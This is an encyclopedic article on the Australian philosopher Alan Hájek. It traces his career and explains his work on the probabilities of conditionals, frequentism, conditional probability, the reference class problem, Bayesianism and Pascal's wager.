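# Alan Hájek: career and work in probability and decision theory

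## Education in statistics and philosophy, to 1993

Alan Hájek is an Australian philosopher who works on probability, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and conditionals (sentences built with "if"). He is a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and ANU's *Professor Alan Hájek* page lists him in its School of Philosophy and two of its research centres. His field is formal epistemology, which uses mathematical tools, chiefly probability theory, to study belief, evidence and rational choice. Much of his work goes back to a question he asked as an undergraduate about what the "P" in a probability equation means.

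In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Hájek recalled that his statistics professors kept writing equations of the form "P of this equals P of that". He asked one of them what probability was, and the professor looked at him as if he needed medication and replied, "That's a philosophical question." When a forecast gave rain a probability of 0.3, Hájek understood the part about rain but could not say what the number added.

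Hájek took an honours degree in statistics and mathematics at the University of Melbourne in 1982 and won the Dwight Prize in Statistics. He then began a master's in statistics but, by his own account, got only as far as photocopying the article his supervisor wanted him to read. He gave up and went travelling. At the University of Western Ontario in Canada, a friend who had switched to philosophy showed him the course list, and Hájek decided on the spot to switch too. He received an MA in philosophy there in 1986 and a PhD from Princeton in 1993. These dates come from his profile on AcademicJobs, a recruitment site.

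Princeton also gave him its Porter Ogden Jacobus Fellowship, which 80,000 Hours described as recognising the highest scholarly excellence among graduate students in every discipline. David Lewis and Bas van Fraassen, who were teaching at Princeton when Hájek was there, had published opposing papers in 1976 on the problem he took up. At Princeton he also noticed that someone who asked a good question at one talk would ask a similar one three weeks later, and he started writing such moves down. His list now has hundreds of entries, including "Check extreme cases".

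### The basic concepts

The probability calculus is a short set of rules. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, a proposition that must be true has probability 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing two and a 1/6 probability of landing six, so it has a 1/3 probability of landing two or six.

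These rules don't specify what the numbers measure. They can measure credence, a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, or chance, an objective probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A person can have a credence about a chance. For example, a gambler who is only half confident that a die is fair has a credence of 1/2 that each face has a chance of 1/6.

The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. The standard definition is the ratio formula, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which requires P(B) to be above zero. For example, the probability that a fair die lands six, given that it lands even, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Hájek later rejected the formula as a definition in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. Bayesianism also uses conditional probability in its account of learning. It holds that rational credences obey the probability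 calculus and that a person who learns B should adopt the credences they previously had given B, which is called conditionalizing.

Decision theory combines probabilities with values. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If utility equals the dollar amount, a bet on a fair coin that pays $1 on tails and $2 on heads has an expected utility of 1/2 × $1 + 1/2 × $2 = $1.50.

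### The probability of "if"

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, connected the meaning of conditional statements with the theory of conditional probability. The resulting claim, Stalnaker's thesis, is that the probability of "if A, then B" equals P(B|A) whenever P(A) is above zero. For example, most people would put the probability of "if the die lands even, it lands six" at one in three, which is also the probability of six given even. If the thesis held, it would largely determine what "if" means, because the conditional would be whichever proposition had the right probability in every case.

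The thesis does better than elementary logic textbooks, which treat "if A, then B" as equivalent to "not A, or B". On that reading, the sentence about the die is true whenever the die lands odd or six, so its probability is 2/3, which is plainly too high. Experiments also support the thesis. In three published in 2007, David Over and colleagues asked people about everyday conditionals, such as one linking the cost of petrol to traffic congestion, and conditional probability predicted the answers far better than three rival rules.

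Lewis had shown in 1976 that the thesis leads to absurdity, assuming that "if" means the same thing for people with different beliefs and that someone who satisfies the thesis still does so after conditionalizing on new evidence. In the die example, a person who learned that the die had landed six would have to give "if even, then six" a probability of 1, and a person who learned that it had not would have to give it 0. Before anyone looks, the probability of the conditional is the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each discovery is, which is 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6. But the thesis requires 1/3. In general, the thesis and the two assumptions imply that P(B|A) equals P(B), so no A could ever bear on any B. The only exceptions are trivial sets of beliefs, which contain too few possibilities to construct the example, so philosophers call this a triviality result.

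Critics objected to the second assumption. They argued that not every proposition could be somebody's total evidence, and that a sensible person might never become completely certain of any evidence. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answered both objections with new proofs. One requires conditionalizing only on a finite set of evidence propositions. The other replaces conditionalizing with a rule, due to Richard Jeffrey, that raises the probability of the evidence without taking it to 1. Lewis conceded that his arguments left one rival view "unscathed". On that view, "if" has no fixed meaning, and each set of credences has its own conditional.

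### The counting argument of 1989

Hájek argued against that rival view while still a graduate student, in a six-page paper called "Probabilities of Conditionals – Revisited". His argument relies on counting the values of a single probability function, and involves no change of belief or comparison between people.

A fair lottery with three tickets can turn out in three ways, which philosophers call possible worlds. A proposition about the draw corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, so there are eight propositions, from "no ticket wins" to "some ticket wins". Each has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Under Stalnaker's thesis, the conditional "if ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, ticket 1 wins" must have the same probability as ticket 1 winning given that ticket 1 or 2 does, which is 1/2. None of the eight propositions has that probability, so the conditional cannot be any of them.

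The fairness of the lottery makes no difference. Weight the tickets 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and every proposition has a probability that is some number of sixths, while the probability of ticket 1, given that ticket 1 or 3 wins, is 1/4. Hájek proved that the shortage is general. In the summary he gave later, in *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, any probability function with finitely many values has strictly more distinct conditional probabilities than probabilities of conditionals, so the two cannot pair off. (Functions with only one or two possible worlds are the trivial exception.)

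Demir (2017), in *Stalnaker's Hypothesis*, reconstructs the proof step by step, in substance as follows. There are at least three worlds, each with a positive probability, and the probabilities in increasing order are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Suppose for now that all of them are below 1/2. For any world i other than world 1, the probability of world 1 given that world i is ruled out is p₁/(1 − pᵢ). This is more than p₁ but, because pᵢ is below 1/2, less than 2p₁, and therefore less than p₁ + p₂.

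If the thesis holds, some proposition has exactly that probability. A proposition true in two or more worlds has a probability of at least p₁ + p₂, which is too high, so this one must be true in just one world, and its probability must be one of p₂ to pₙ. As i runs from 2 to n, the conditional probabilities rise in step with p₂ to pₙ and have ties in the same places. The two lists therefore have the same number of distinct values, and since every value in the first appears in the second, they must match in order, so p₁/(1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ for each i. Rearranging gives pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p₁, which has only one solution below 1/2, so p₂ to pₙ are all equal.

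Ruling out world 1 instead raises the probability of world 2 to p₂/(1 − p₁). With three or more worlds, this figure lies strictly between p₂ and p₁ + p₂, and no proposition has a probability in that gap, so the thesis fails. If one world has a probability of 1/2 or more, the same steps work with that world left off the list, because its probability is already at least p₁ + p₂ and so cannot fill a gap.

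Demir thinks the proof begs the question. He objects to the claim that only p₂ to pₙ are available between p₁ and p₁ + p₂. If Stalnaker's thesis were true, he argues, conditionals would have further probabilities in that interval. In 2012 Hájek raised the natural answer with him, that a proposition is a set of worlds and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those worlds, so there are no further probabilities. Demir replies that a defender of the thesis need not accept that conditionals are sets of worlds. That is true, but it looks more like rejecting a premise than finding a fallacy. Hájek assumed that "if A, then B" is one of the propositions in the space under discussion. The more developed replies reject this assumption, and so need another account of what the conditional is.

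### Richer spaces

Van Fraassen answers that the lottery was described too coarsely. He had proved in 1976 that any probability function on a modest set of ordinary propositions can be extended to a larger space that includes conditionals. The extension leaves every original probability unchanged and gives the conditionals the probabilities the thesis assigns them.

Węgrecki and Wroński (2022), in *Revisiting the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability*, give a finite construction that shows how this works. Applied to the lottery, it splits each of the three outcomes into two halves, each with probability 1/6. The conditional "if ticket 1 or 2 wins, ticket 1 wins" is then true in both halves of the outcome where ticket 1 wins and in one half of the outcome where ticket 3 wins. Its probability is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as required. The two halves of the outcome where ticket 3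 wins can be thought of as differing in which other ticket would have won if ticket 3 had not. The spaces grow quickly. If there are four worlds to begin with, the construction splits each into 24, making 96.

Hájek's counting argument also applies to the enlarged space. Six equally probable worlds give probabilities in sixths, and ruling out one of them produces a conditional probability of 1/5. Conditionals about the new, finer propositions therefore need another enlargement, and so on. Węgrecki and Wroński can repeat their construction to cover conditionals nested inside conditionals to any depth fixed in advance. Satisfying the thesis without such a limit requires an infinite space in which every proposition with a positive probability divides into smaller ones. Hájek's theorem therefore holds for the spaces it covers, but it remains open whether ordinary speakers' "if" depends on so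 much hidden structure.

If each person's credences come with a different conditional, two people who argue about an "if" sentence may mean different things by it, which is why Lewis assumed a fixed meaning. Van Fraassen (2024), in *Probabilities of Conditionals*, still defends the thesis and accepts this consequence. Peter says that Paul would die if he jumped, and Paul says he would not, because he would never jump without a safety net. Van Fraassen suggests that they disagree much as two people do when one says "I think so" and the other says "I don't think so". Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, proved the consistency of a version of the thesis in which the meaning of "if" depends on the evidence in play.

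Hájek continued to argue against the thesis in *Triviality Pursuit* (2011), claiming that a person who follows it will find some propositions credible but impossible to learn. Van Fraassen illustrates the point with a die. By the thesis, "if it lands two or six, it lands six" has a probability of 1/2, so its negation does too. The probability that the die lands on neither two nor six is 2/3. Since these probabilities add up to more than 1, there is a probability of at least 1/6 that the die lands on neither and the conditional is false. Yet nobody who follows the thesis can become certain of this. Certainty would reduce the probability of "two or six" to zero, and in van Fraassen's system a conditional whose "if" part has zero probability is automatically certain, which contradicts being certain that it is false.

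Hájek regards this as a serious objection. Van Fraassen replies that talk about chance has the same feature without any conditionals. "The six won't come up, but its chance isn't zero" is quite likely to be true before a toss. But anyone certain of it would be sure that a six had some chance of happening while giving it no credence. The comparison weakens the charge that the thesis is uniquely odd, though a critic can still count the unlearnable propositions against it.

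### Conditionals without truth values

Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington respond more radically to the triviality result. Lewis and Stalnaker both gave up the equation between the two probabilities, whereas Adams kept it and gave up the idea that a conditional is a proposition. Edgington (1986) also argued that a conditional has no truth conditions, and that to be confident that if A, then B is to be confident of B on the supposition that A. The figure of 1/2 in the lottery is then not the probability that anything is true, so there is no missing proposition to look for. This view fits the experiments well, since it predicts people's answers without needing an elaborate space.

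The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* notes that the difficulty comes with longer sentences. "If the light comes on if you press the switch, the wiring is sound" contains the conditional "the light comes on if you press the switch." Logicians usually explain a complex sentence through the truth or falsity of its parts, but this part is neither true nor false.

A compromise gives conditionals a truth value only some of the time. "If ticket 1 or 2 wins, ticket 1 wins" is true if ticket 1 wins, false if ticket 2 wins, and undefined if ticket 3 wins. Its probability, counting only the cases where it has a truth value, is 1/2. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, points out that Lewis sketched something close to this in a textbook he abandoned, years before his triviality proof. The compromise avoids the triviality proofs because its "probabilities"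 do not obey the ordinary rules. But it has a problem with conditionals joined by "and". In "if it rains we'll stay in, and if it doesn't we'll go out", one half is always undefined, so on the most natural rule for "and" the whole sentence could never be true.

In *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, Hájek uses the 1989 counting argument against Adams's claim. The claim is often stated in terms of assertibility: how fit a conditional is to be asserted is supposed to equal the conditional probability. If so, there must be more grades of assertibility than there are unconditional probabilities. Hájek finds that implausible because he expects assertibility to be the coarser measure. The argument has less force against Edgington, who can say that the finer grades were conditional probabilities all along.

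His doctoral dissertation, *The Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (1993), brought this work together. He distinguished four versions of the hypothesis and argued that virtually none of its precise forms is tenable. Based on earlier work, he declared one version refuted and another moribund, and he extended that work by generalizing Lewis's second triviality result. He then refuted a third version and cast "serious doubt" on the fourth. He closed by proposing the "ambiguity thesis", that "conditional probability" sometimes means the ratio and sometimes the probability of a conditional. He took the failure of Stalnaker's thesis to show that these are different quantities, and wrote that philosophers had been in the grip of a dogma that conditional probability has a single analysis, the ratio formula.

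## Teaching at Caltech and work on the meaning of probability, from 1992

Hájek began teaching at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1992, a year before he received his doctorate, and stayed until he moved to Canberra. He spent the spring of 2002 as a visiting fellow in Pittsburgh, where, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Alan Hájek* page, his project was "On Uncertainty: The Philosophical Foundations of Probability". During his Caltech years he also worked on Pascal's wager and the Pasadena game, but his main subject was still the meaning of probability. He argued that a probability is not a frequency, and that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability.

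### Philosophical heuristics

At Caltech, Hájek had ten weeks to show very able students how philosophers work. He assigned classic authors such as Descartes and Hume, and also taught techniques from the list he had started at Princeton. He calls these techniques heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't always work. He told 80,000 Hours that people find it hard to criticise their own work, and that a heuristic can help them find a problem before somebody else points it out.

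"Check extreme cases" is advice about where to look for counterexamples. Take the thesis that every event has a cause. There are too many events to examine, so Hájek suggests starting with the first one. If the Big Bang was the first event, nothing came before it to cause it, and the thesis is false. Someone could still dispute that description of the Big Bang, but the vague question is now a specific one. One objection is that many good rules fail in extreme cases. Hájek replies that people tend to overlook extreme cases because they spend their lives among normal ones, and that philosophers often claim their theses hold without exception.

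He also tells people to imagine the word "the" in neon lights, because "the X" usually presupposes that there is exactly one X. "Do the right thing" goes wrong if several actions are equally right, or if a moral dilemma leaves no right action. The instruction to choose the option that maximises expected utility can go wrong in the same two ways. Two options might tie, or the options might keep getting better without end, so that none is best.

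Some philosophers are suspicious of such lists, as though the techniques were shallow and Hájek were giving away trade secrets. He answers that nobody objects when a chess book advises players to castle early. Neither chess players nor philosophers should follow such advice mindlessly, and he gives an example of a heuristic that can mislead. One can often reasonably argue that if each step in a series is possible, the next one is too. But the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on gets arbitrarily close to zero and never reaches it. He later gave seven lectures on heuristics at Soochow University in Taipei.

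### Thirty arguments against frequentism

Frequentists say that the chance of heads is the proportion of tosses that land heads. Hájek thinks this may still be the most popular account of probability among scientists. He accepts that long-run frequencies are usually good evidence about chances, but he denies that they are the same thing. He first made the case in a single paper with thirty arguments. The journal told him it was good but twice as long as it could publish, so he split it in two. In *“Mises Redux” — Redux* (1996), he gave fifteen arguments against finite frequentism, which counts only the trials that actually take place.

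Some events happen only once. Physicists say that a radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. If there were only one radium atom in the universe, it would either decay in that time or not, so the frequency of decay would be 0 or 1, and a finite frequentist would have to say that the chance was too. If there are other radium atoms, counting them gives a more sensible number. But then this atom's chance of decaying depends on what happens to atoms that may be light years away, even though the chance seems to be a fact about the atom itself.

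More trials reduce the problem but do not remove it. Two tosses of a coin can give a frequency of heads of only 0, 1/2 or 1, so under finite frequentism a coin tossed only twice could not be slightly biased. With n tosses, the possible frequencies are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, which include 1/2 only when n is even. Finite frequentism therefore implies that a coin tossed an odd number of times in total cannot be fair. A coin that landed heads on 50 of its first 100 tosses would not be fair if someone tossed it once more and never again.

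The theory also implies that the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads, can be good reasoning. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair and will be tossed ten times, and the first five tosses land heads. For a finite frequentist, a chance of 1/2 just means five heads in ten tosses, so the remaining five are certain to land tails.

Hájek's most general objection is that a fair coin can produce any sequence. The probability that it lands heads ten times out of ten is 1/1,024, which is small but not zero. A finite frequentist has to say that a coin with that record had a chance of heads of 1, and so was not fair.

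Hypothetical frequentists try to avoid these problems by defining the chance of heads as the proportion of heads that a coin would approach if it were tossed forever. In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009), Hájek compared his attack on this view to the stabbing in *Murder on the Orient Express* and wrote that "many of the blows may well be fatal on their own".

One of his objections is that a real coin, such as the 20-cent piece in his pocket, would disintegrate long before it had been tossed infinitely many times. To survive, it would have to break the laws of nature, and he doubts that there is any fact about how such a coin would land. The theory has also lost its main attraction, that anyone could find a probability by counting.

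Even if a fair coin could be tossed forever, the frequency of heads might not approach 1/2. Mathematicians have proved that it does so "with probability 1", which still allows the coin to land heads every time. That sequence has a probability of zero, but so does every other infinite sequence of heads and tails, and one of them has to occur.

The most promising reply gives up part of the theory. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (2022) distinguishes an idealization, a separate imaginary system such as a coin that never wears out, from an approximation, an inexact description of the real system. The paper accepts Hájek's arguments as excellent reasons not to treat infinite frequencies as idealizations, but not as reasons against using them as approximations. This greatly weakens some of his examples. A coin that lands heads 500 times in 1,001 tosses has a frequency of about 0.4995,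 which is close enough to 1/2 for any practical purpose. The reply helps much less with a coin tossed only once, or with a fair coin that happens to land heads every time. It also defends a weaker claim than the one Hájek attacked, that a probability simply is a frequency.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Hájek developed a complaint he had made at the end of his dissertation. Textbooks present the ratio formula, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as a definition. Hájek argued that it is a theory of an existing concept, so it could be wrong in a way that a stipulated definition of a new symbol could not. People understand phrases such as "it's likely, given that" before they learn any mathematics, and philosophers rely on that understanding when they use conditional probability to explain learning or causation.

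His best-known example, which he credits to the mathematician Émile Borel, is a point chosen at random on the surface of a perfect sphere. The probability that it lies in a region is proportional to the region's area. Given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator is a line and has no area, so the probability of landing on it is 0, and the ratio formula gives 0/0.

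This is common. At most two mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability of at least 1/2, at most three can have at least 1/3, and so on. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so one could in principle list all the mutually exclusive propositions with positive probability, one after another. The points on a line are too numerous to list this way, so when there are that many mutually exclusive possibilities, almost all of them must lack an ordinary positive probability.

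The problem also arises with an ordinary die. A person who learns that it landed odd, and conditionalizes, gives "it landed even" a credence of 0. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1, but the formula no longer gives a value. Some philosophers reply that a rational person never gives a credence of 0 to anything possible. Hájek points out that on this view learning by conditionalizing is always irrational, since it makes a person certain of the evidence.

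Another suggestion is to give the equator an infinitesimal probability, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the equator has probability ε, its western half has ε/2, and the ratio is the desired 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal ε is. Mathematicians can prove that such numbers exist, but the proof doesn't single any of them out.

A third approach is to surround the equator with a narrow band and calculate the ratio as the band shrinks. A band of even width gives 1/2. But if the band is always twice as wide in the west as in the east, about two thirds of its area is in the west, so the ratio approaches 2/3. Someone who prefers the even band needs a reason that does not already assume the answer is 1/2.

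Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician whose 1933 axioms became the standard ones, knew about the problem and had a more sophisticated answer. In his theory, a probability is conditional on an experiment with a whole family of possible results. An experiment might, for example, report the latitude of the point. Each result receives a conditional probability, and the values must average out correctly. For any group of results B, the average of the conditional probabilities of A over B, multiplied by P(B), must equal P(A and B). If every latitude gives the western hemisphere a probability of 1/2, this works for every band of latitudes, because half of each band is in the west. (Strictly, changing the value at one latitude would not affect any average, so symmetry or continuity has to settle the value for the equator itself.)

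The answer can depend on which experiment reveals that the point is on the equator. Suppose that instead of latitude, the experiment reports which great circle the point lies on, out of all those that pass through the two places where the equator meets longitudes 0° and 180°. These circles crowd together at the two meeting places and spread apart between them, so points on any one circle are less likely to be near the ends. The stretch of the equator within 45° of longitude 0° is a quarter of its length. If the experiment reports latitude, that stretch has a conditional probability of 1/4, but if it reports great circles, the figure is about 0.15. (The western half gets 1/2 either way.)

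Philosophers call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei describe the "radical" reaction as taking conditional probability as primitive, and contrast it with a "conservative" reaction that resolves the paradox without doing so. A conservative can say that the different answers don't contradict each other, because finding the point's latitude and finding its great circle are different ways of learning about the point.

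Hájek accepts that Kolmogorov's theory gives the expected answer for the equator, so the strongest part of his case concerns propositions with no probability at all. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that someone called Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. But a person who knows nothing about Joe may reasonably have no credence about whether he will toss it, and then the ratio can't be calculated. Kolmogorov's theory has the same difficulty, because it also starts from unconditional probabilities.

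Hájek rejects the reply that ignorance makes the toss 50% likely, because the same reasoning would give a probability of 1/2 to someone's tossing the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda" and another 1/2 to their doing so while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". A better reply is to represent the ignorant person by a set of probability functions, each with a different value for the toss but all with a ratio of 1/2. Hájek answers that this adds something to the ratio formula, and that deciding which functions belong in the set already requires knowing the person's conditional credences. Defenders of the formula can accept the first point, since they still use only ratios. The second is more serious, because the formula would then rely on the conditional credences it is supposed to define.

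He concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion. The unconditional probability of A is then its probability given something that must be true, such as "everything is identical to itself". The philosopher Karl Popper had already written axioms of this kind. One of them says that the probability of A and B, given C, equals the probability of A given both B and C, multiplied by the probability of B given C. When C is a necessary truth and B has positive probability, the ratio formula follows. The formula still constrains conditional probabilities where both of its terms exist, but other conditional probabilities can exist without it.

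These axioms allow an answer of 1/2 for the equator but don't explain why it is right, so the appeal to symmetry is still necessary. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran names Hájek as perhaps the most prominent supporter of treating conditional probability as primitive.

### The reference class problem

A person belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that in some country 90% of 60-year-olds live for another ten years, compared with 80% of those who smoke and 95% of those who run marathons. What is the probability that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live that long? Each group, or reference class, gives a different probability. If the class is narrowed to people more and more like this one, it eventually contains only this person, and the single-case problem returns.

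Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as one for frequentists, and often as a fatal one. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the other main interpretations of probability face it as well. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how someone divides them up. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a proposition, so it varies with the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of an experimental set-up to produce a result, and one event can belong to several kinds of set-up.

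The reference class problem can also arise for people who interpret probabilities as credences. A credence belongs to a person and doesn't itself need a reference class, but anyone who thinks credences should follow known frequencies has to decide which frequencies to follow. They can avoid this decision by allowing any credences that obey the probability calculus, but Hájek objects that such a view doesn't make clear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide to life.

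Taking conditional probability as basic removes part of the puzzle. The probability of survival given that someone smokes and the probability given that they run marathons are different quantities, so they don't conflict. The mistake was to assume that there had to be exactly one probability of survival.

Hájek accepts that the smoker still has the practical problem of deciding which number to use. Devanesan finds the same problem in medicine, where another philosopher, Jonathan Fuller, had proposed interpreting a patient's probabilities as credences about that individual. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain those credences, which leads back to the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is more optimistic about systems that use statistics and machine learning to make many individual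 predictions at once. It argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across all the predictions, although they can't solve it for any one person.

### Doubts about Bayesianism

Hájek told 80,000 Hours that he calls himself a Bayesian on some days and is less sure on others. He thinks people have degrees of confidence, that some ways of managing them are better than others, and that Bayesianism is a good model of how to manage them. Some of his doubts come from the problems above. For example, someone who learns exactly when a radium atom decayed has learned something that previously had probability 0, and the ratio formula gives no way to update on it.

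The precision of numerical credences also bothers him. His credence in rain tomorrow may be roughly 0.6, but not 0.6 to infinitely many decimal places. Replacing the number with a range from 0.5 to 0.7 seems to make matters worse, since there are then two exact numbers to justify.

Another worry concerns where credences start. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw 65 gave substantially higher estimates, though they knew that the wheel had nothing to do with the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the most permissive form of Bayesianism, a person may start with any credences, called priors, that obey the probability calculus. Hájek points out that someone could choose their priors by spinning a wheel, and that the result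 would still influence their credences after they had learned from evidence. He asks why this is rational if anchoring is not.

The usual reply is that evidence eventually outweighs the priors. Suppose that a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. Ann starts with a credence of 1/2 that it is two-headed, and Bob starts with 1/100. Each head doubles their odds that the coin is two-headed. After five heads, Ann is about 97% confident and Bob about 24%, but after twenty, both are more than 99.9% confident. Mathematicians have proved that, under suitable conditions, such disagreements disappear in the limit.

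Hájek answers with John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. Nobody reaches the limit, and at every earlier stage some influence of the prior can remain. For Ann and Bob, that influence soon becomes too small to matter. But someone who started with a credence of one in a billion would still be only about 0.1% confident after twenty heads, and someone who started at zero would stay there. How quickly evidence overcomes a prior therefore depends on the prior, and the permissive view allows priors to be arbitrarily extreme.

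He thinks the better reply is to restrict the priors. An obvious restriction is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. If a prize is behind one of three doors and there is no other evidence, the principle gives each door a probability of 1/3, and nobody would give the first door 1/17 on the basis of a feeling. But the same principle gave a probability of 1/2 to tossing a coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda". Hájek finds it compelling in some restricted cases, but he has no general rule for choosing priors.

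## Infinite and undefined expected values, from 2003

The usual advice for acting on one's credences is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its possible values. Starting in 2003, while still at Caltech, Hájek published a series of papers on cases in which that average is infinite or doesn't exist. He argues that giving even the slightest credence to these far-fetched cases may leave someone unable to rank ordinary options.

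### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. He argued instead that belief is the best bet. Since people can't believe at will, "wagering for God" means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, set out the outcomes in a table like this one, where a, b and c are ordinary finite values:

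| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Let p be a person's credence that God exists. Wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a, which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of p × b + (1 − p) × c, which is finite. So if rationality requires people to have a positive credence in God and to maximise expected utility, it seems to require them to wager for God.

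Most critics had attacked one of Pascal's premises. Denis Diderot, for example, pointed out that there might be more than one God to consider. Hájek granted every premise and argued that the conclusion still doesn't follow, which makes the argument invalid. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. This is a mixed strategy, a choice left to a chance device. Its expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite. That sum is still infinite, so the strategy has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright.

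Wagering for God only if a particular lottery ticket wins, or only if a meteor tunnels through a mountain, also has infinite expected value. The same is true of actions that don't involve a chance device. A person who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up religious, and so does a devil worshipper. Either chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. On Pascal's reasoning, every action is therefore as good as every other, and Hájek concluded that the wager "fails in the worst possible way". He credited the core of the objection to Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, who had published versions of it in the 1980s.

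*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, a reply to Hájek, says the coin might appeal to an atheist because, with long enough odds, they could match the expected utility of believing while probably avoiding the trouble of it. One might object that a person whose coin lands tails faces Pascal's choice again, and should keep tossing until it lands heads. Hájek answered in a footnote that after tails, the person's expected utility is still infinite whatever they do next, so Pascal's premises give them no reason to toss again.

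George Schlesinger had suggested breaking ties between options by choosing the one most likely to win the prize. This rule favours wagering outright over tossing a coin. Hájek finds it plausible, but it is an extra premise, so Pascal's own argument remains invalid. He told 80,000 Hours that people would be using the tiebreaker all the time, because there are so many ways to get infinite expected utility, and that he would like to see the rule derived from something more general.

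He thinks Paul Bartha's relative utility theory can do that. It compares options A and B by how far each lies above a baseline Z, using the ratio (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)), where U is utility. Infinity divided by infinity is undefined, so when rewards are infinite, the ratios have to come from a person's preferences between gambles. If the baseline is an ordinary life, a half chance of salvation is worth half as much as salvation, so wagering outright is better than tossing the coin.

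### Repairing the wager

Hájek also offered four repairs. The simplest replaces infinity with a large finite number. There are only finitely many people, so there is a lowest positive credence in God among them. Suppose it is one in a billion, that a religious life reduces happiness by 10 units if there is no God, and that wagering against a real God brings nothing. A heaven worth ten billion units is then just enough to make wagering for God the better bet for everyone with a positive credence. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager no longer has the same expected value as wagering outright, because half of ten billion is less than ten billion.

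Another repair uses the surreal numbers, a system invented by John Conway in which infinite numbers obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If salvation is worth the infinite number ω, a 50% chance of it is worth ω/2, which is smaller. But this version can fail for someone whose credence in God is the infinitesimal 1/ω, because their chance of salvation is worth 1/ω × ω = 1, which ordinary pleasures can easily exceed.

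Hájek's deeper objection is that the repairs don't fit Pascal's theology. Pascal regarded salvation as the best thing possible, and wrote that one added to infinity "adds nothing to it". But a heaven worth ten billion units could have been worth eleven billion, and one worth ω could have been worth ω + 1, or even ω², which is ω times as much. Pascal's argument needs a reward that doesn't grow when something is added to it but does shrink when it is multiplied by a half, and Hájek saw no prospect of finding one.

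How much the mixed-strategy objection matters depends on how closely the argument has to follow Pascal. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) call it a formal problem, not a substantive one. Anyone offered a 90% or a 10% chance of an infinite reward should obviously take the 90%. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible if this required it. For someone deciding how to live, that seems the right priority. In 2018, Hájek suggested a valid version that keeps salvation unsurpassable by making damnation infinitely bad, though this fits poorly with Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy. In *Blaise and Bayes*, he argued that Pascal's other wagers are invalid too.

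He returned to the subject with Elizabeth Jackson in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Pascal*. PhilArchive lists the chapter as forthcoming, and the draft cites work from 2024. They examine how the wager fares with different kinds of credence. The argument fails for someone whose credence in God's existence is exactly zero, because zero times infinity is zero. It also fails for someone who has no credence about God at all, because they have nothing to multiply by infinity.

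The chapter also extends the invalidity objection to people who are still deliberating. Someone who is still making up their mind has some chance of deciding for God, so they already have infinite expected utility and may as well keep deliberating. Some philosophers hold that nobody can rationally have credences about a choice while they are making it. Hájek disagrees, but says that the wager would be invalid even if they were right, because the expected utility of deliberating would be undefined, and infinity does not exceed an undefined quantity.

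### The St Petersburg game

Every payoff in the St Petersburg game is finite, whereas Pascal's table contains an infinite reward. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and 2ⁿ dollars on toss n. The expected payoff is 1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 and so on, or $1 + $1 + $1 without end. A person who maximises expected dollars should therefore pay any finite price to play, although the chance of winning more than $100 is only 1 in 64.

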